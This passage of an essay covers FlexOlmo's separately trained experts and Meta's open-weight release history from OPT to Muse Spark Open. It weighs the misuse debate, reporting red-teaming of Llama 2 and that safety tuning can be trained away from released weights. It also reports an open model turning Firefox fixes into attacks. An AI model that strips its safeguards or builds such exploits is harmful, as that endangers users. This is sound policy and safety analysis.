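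The combined model also needs a router, which decides which experts handle each token. Routers normally learn this from all the data at once, which would require the owners to pool their data. In FlexOlmo, each owner instead runs a sample of documents through a program that turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers representing what the text is about. The average of these embeddings is the starting point for the expert's entry in the router, *r*ᵢ, which the owner then adjusts while training the expert. When the model processes a token, represented by another list of numbers *x*, the router computes a score for each expert, *r*ᵢ · *x*, which is higher the more closely the token matches that expert's documents. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. An expert can be removed without retraining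 by deleting it and its router entry.

Zettlemoyer's slides show results for a version with one public expert and three others. AGIEval consists of questions from admission and similar exams, and Math2 is the average score on two mathematics tests.

| Model | AGIEval | Math2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 39 | 8 |
| Math expert | 41 | 50 |
| Code expert | 29 | 6 |
| Educational-text expert | 40 | 13 |
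| Branch-Train-Merge | 44 | 21 |
| FlexOlmo, combined | 46 | 51 |

On AGIEval, no single expert scored above 41, so the combined model's 46 must come from using several together. On Math2, by contrast, nearly all the skill is in the math expert, and the difficulty is keeping it when the experts are merged. Branch-Train-Merge lost more than half of that skill, while FlexOlmo kept all of it. Most of this difference came from training each expert beside the frozen public one. Without that step, a version of FlexOlmo scored only 19 on Math2.

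Keeping the data separate still lowers performance. Across all the tests for this version, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a conventional model of the same type, trained on all the pooled data using about twice the computing, averaged 51.5. A larger version with seven specialised experts scored 48.5 on Math2, while its math expert alone scored 53.1.

Shi and colleagues tested removal by taking the news expert out of the larger model. The model's score for writing news articles fell, and its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. But the public model had already scored 76.0 on news writing, even though the team had filtered news out of its training text, and the full model scored only 80.7. Deleting an expert guarantees that its data no longer affects the model, but the ability may remain because other text may teach much the same thing. The method would work better for a skill like mathematics,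 which the public model almost entirely lacked. Anyone hoping to remove a dangerous ability this way would first have to find out whether the public model already had it.

An owner who shares an expert might also worry that other people could recover the private documents from it. The team tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave a model the opening of each document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 percent for the math expert alone and 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with that expert. It was 0.1 percent for a public model that had never seen the data, because some passages are easy to guess. These rates are low, and the team had chosen the data most likely to leak. Still, 0.7 percent of 10,000 documents is 70, which would be a serious breach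 if they were medical records. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommended differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what a model can reveal about its data. Zettlemoyer's slides list strong privacy guarantees without a loss of performance as an unsolved problem.

Open release has already helped others develop the design. A Danish group that wants hospitals and public bodies to contribute to Danish-language models built a smaller variant, FlexMoRE. According to Ai2, which had no part in the research, the best version outperformed a FlexOlmo-style model while having less than a third as many weights.

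The risk of misuse depends largely on who decides which experts are switched on. Shi and colleagues gave the example of an expert trained on toxic text, which researchers could use to detect abuse and a developer would switch off in a product for the general public. This works when the developer runs the model. Ai2 (2025) wrote in its newsletter that data owners "can decide when their data is active in the model". But Ai2 has published the combined model for download, and anyone who has downloaded it can run all the experts it contains, whatever the data owners decide later. Before releasing a model, a developer could choose to keep a sensitive expert on its own computers and publish only the rest, which would be much harder with an ordinary model.

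## How does his record compare with Meta's release policy for Llama?

After OPT, Meta's main open models were the Llama family. Zettlemoyer is a research director at Meta, but the Llama papers do not list him as a contributor, and nothing shows that he had a say in the models' release. Llama's terms reflect company policy, and comparing them with OPT's shows how far Meta moved from the conditions in the OPT paper, which he co-wrote.

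### His part in Llama

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the first Llama paper, has fourteen authors, and Zettlemoyer is not one of them. *Llama 2* (2023) does not list him as an author or contributor either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and "contributors", who worked on it for at least a fifth. It also has a long note thanking other people who helped. Zettlemoyer is absent from all three lists. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, reprints a list of Meta's Llama contributors ordered by first name, with no Luke between Lukas and Luxin. That list is second-hand and has obvious copying errors, so it is weaker evidence.

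Three of his co-authors on the OPT paper, Naman Goyal, Todor Mihaylov and Punit Singh Koura, were core contributors to Llama 3, as was his former student Suchin Gururangan. The Llama 3 paper also cites LIMA, a post-training paper he co-wrote, for the "surprising effectiveness of lightweight alignment procedures", then explains that Llama 3 used millions of human instructions and preference judgments instead.

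Zettlemoyer's slides and abstracts do not discuss Meta's licences. If he has commented publicly on Llama's release, a likely place is his TWIML AI interview, which came out three months after Llama 2.

### The first Llama and its leak

Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023 on nearly the same terms as OPT-175B. It offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a noncommercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Zettlemoyer and his co-authors had given the same reason for OPT's licence, and Meta also repeated the OPT paper's argument about research access.

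Meta screened access to LLaMA more broadly than access to OPT. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but Meta's LLaMA announcement made no such exception for smaller models. The smaller LLaMA models warranted more care. Touvron and colleagues reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single GPU. Hardware requirements had kept most people from running OPT-175B, and LLaMA largely removed that barrier.

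Within days, someone put the weights online. Fortune (2023) reported that they had appeared on the message board 4chan and that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse such as fraud, malware and harassment. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Hawley's office.

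Better vetting would have made a leak less likely, but every approved applicant received a complete copy of the weights, so one recipient who was careless or unwilling to follow the terms was enough to make them public. OPT's gated release had the same weakness, so the leak also counts against its compromise between closed and open weights. A developer who concludes that gating is unreliable can either keep the weights on its own computers or release them without screening.

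### Commercial terms

In July 2023 Meta stopped screening applicants and released Llama 2, for research and commercial use, to anyone who accepted its licence and acceptable use policy. The table lists the main changes since OPT.

| Model | Who could get the weights | Commercial use | Largest version released, in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (May 2022) | Approved researchers for the largest model, anyone for most others | No | 175 billion |
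| LLaMA (February 2023) | Approved researchers | No | 65 billion |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Anyone who accepted the licence | Yes, except for the largest companies | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Anyone who accepted the licence | Yes, except for the largest companies | 405 billion |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Anyone who accepted the licence, with limits in the EU | Yes, except for the largest companies | 400 billion |
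| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Yes, on "limited commercial terms" | 816 billion |

The *Llama 2* paper still gave scientific reasons for openness, arguing that many outside researchers would find risks that one company would miss. It also called openness a way to democratise access, and added that open models would let small businesses build on the technology and would spread economic growth. With OPT, Meta had wanted researchers to measure the model's limits before companies deployed it, but fourteen months later it opened Llama 2 to both groups at once.

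Meta had also done much more to prepare for misuse than it had with OPT. For Llama 2, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke the chat models into unsafe answers. For the smallest model, several rounds of testing and retraining cut the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour from 1.8 to 0.45. Testers also looked for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the Llama 2 paper describes what they found as marginal.

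These tests measured how well the chat models held up against typed requests, not what the models would do after someone with the weights trained them further. Meta also published the untuned versions. The *Llama 2* paper claims that tuning had helped to "diminish any capabilities" the models offered for purposes such as bioterrorism. If Zettlemoyer is right that post-training mostly exposes and controls abilities from pretraining, the tuning more likely hid such capabilities than removed them.

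Zuckerberg made the fullest case for Meta's policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Much of the letter is about business. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it a standard. He also argued that giving the model away would cost Meta little because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. None of these reasons appears in the OPT paper. There is nothing wrong with them, but unlike the scientific argument, they depend on Meta's commercial position and could stop applying if that position changed.

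Zuckerberg argued that wide scrutiny makes open models less likely to cause accidental harm. He expected governments and large companies, which have more computing power, to use the same models to hold off small groups intent on deliberate harm. He doubted that secrecy would work against a powerful state like China, whose spies could steal a model that fits on a portable drive. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* tied the release more closely to testing. In it, Meta justified publication by the "positive outcomes" of its safety analyses and hoped that outside researchers would find ways to make the models safer.

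The terms on military use changed the most. OPT's licence had banned use for military purposes and surveillance, and Llama's acceptable-use policy also excluded warfare. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that its policy did not allow this. The ban had restricted American contractors, who had reputations and contracts to protect, but it had not stopped the Chinese researchers from using a model they already had.

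Meta gave less attention to reproducibility as the models became products. Touvron and colleagues used only public data and listed the share that came from each source, so another laboratory could at least try to assemble a similar collection. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its assistant. No outside team could assemble that data. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and it withheld rights to the multimodal models from developers based in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, argues that such conditions disqualify Llama.

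Llama also remained centralised in the sense that Zettlemoyer criticises in his AI2050 project, because Meta trained each model alone before sharing it. Llama 4 does use experts. Maverick, the larger released version, sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. But Meta trained all of these experts itself, whereas in FlexOlmo separate data owners contribute them.

### Which models Meta releases now

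In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which made release conditional on tests for catastrophic risks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the listed attacks, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. OPT had no equivalent policy for deciding whether to release a model at all. Its conditions restricted who could have the largest model.

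That July, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", though he still wanted to share the benefits widely. He had presented openness as the safer course in general in the earlier letter, but now treated it as a decision for each model.

Meta's research organisation was shrinking at the same time. Joelle Pineau, who had defended OPT's release, left in 2025. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, whose main work was to publish research. In November Yann LeCun announced that he was leaving. Pineau and LeCun were prominent advocates of open research, but their departures and the job cuts do not show that FAIR abandoned openness.

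By autumn 2026, Meta was publishing some of its models and withholding the most advanced one. On 15 October, Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that anyone could download Muse Spark Open, which is built for programming and for long tasks that it carries out on its own. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a return to openness after a closed period. The Muse family also includes a smaller open model, Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, according to the news site AiSeek (2026).

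Muse Wonder, which Meta launched three days before Muse Spark Open, is more capable but has no public weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang of Meta referred to security and performance. This reverses Meta's approach with OPT, where outside researchers could apply for access to the largest version. Meta also now has its own developer API, which weakens Zuckerberg's argument that Meta has no interest in selling access.

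Meta acknowledged in its announcement that open weights need special care and said it had therefore given Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training. It also reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The extra training should help with ordinary users, but someone with the weights may be able to train it away, and in the same announcement Meta directs developers to tools for further training. Meta published detailed results in a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon", so outsiders could not read all the evidence before the irreversible release of the weights.

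### The objection from misuse

The case against open weights rests on that irreversibility. A company with an API can close abusers' accounts and correct the model for everybody as soon as it finds a new way around its safeguards. A company that has published the weights can do neither. It can release a safer version, but people who want the unsafe one will keep it. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes Hawley and Blumenthal making the same point, that released models "will always be available to bad actors".

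David Evan Harris, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, applied this to disinformation in *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article. He called such models "unsecured" because a propagandist can disable their safety features and then produce false material with no company watching. Giansiracusa's point about the price of propaganda does not answer Harris, who was more concerned with the loss of supervision.

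Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a more limited claim in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that open release had brought large benefits and did not object to it for most models, but they argued that some future models might be able to do such serious harm that developers should not publish the weights, at least at first. Developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as the kind of hosted access that Liang and colleagues had proposed in 2022. This is the stronger objection because it is compatible with everything in the OPT paper about scrutiny. OPT was far less capable than the models Seger and colleagues had in mind.

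The main reply is that safety depends on openness. Researchers cannot find a model's faults or develop defences if a few companies decide who may look, and those companies have a stake in what the researchers find. Percy Liang, who had welcomed OPT, has long argued for outside access on similar grounds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), he, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others asked critics to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, a model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little if thousands of examples are already online. They found that many studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

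Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, but it can support the case for or against open release. It depends on what else is available at release, and it must be estimated again for each new ability.

### What a release adds in 2026

Open models are now close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding, for each open model, the first day the public could use a closed model with the same score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so open models are probably further behind the best model in any laboratory.

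The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity, where misuse is easier to picture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, based on the institute's own tests of slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

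Epoch AI also showed that GLM-5.3, an open model at this level, can turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks. The corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, and the model worked backwards from it to attacks that succeed when a victim clicks once. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument that better-equipped defenders will hold off small attackers. Firefox's developers had already fixed the holes, but users remained exposed during the days it took to deliver the update. More computing power would not have helped the developers unless they also shortened that delay.

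Safeguards have not kept up with these abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, the previous version. The model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it received, so an attacker would not have needed to retrain it to make it comply.

These figures give a company in Meta's position a reasonable defence. If Meta withdrew Muse Spark Open, an attacker could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads every open model on Raschka's index. The 2024 OLMo paper made the same argument about its licence. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an overall score can hide differences in particular dangerous skills, and ease of use also matters. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so hardware requirements limit its misuse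 far less than they did for OPT-175B.

The same figures also show that withholding a model can delay the spread of an ability by some months. During that time, the developer can watch for abuse, and software makers can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their products. The delay ends when any developer publishes a comparable model. The delay is most useful for a model that is ahead of everything people can already download, since releasing it would end the delay for everyone. If Muse Wonder is such a model, the marginal-risk argument for releasing Muse Spark Open also supports keeping Muse Wonder's weights private for now.
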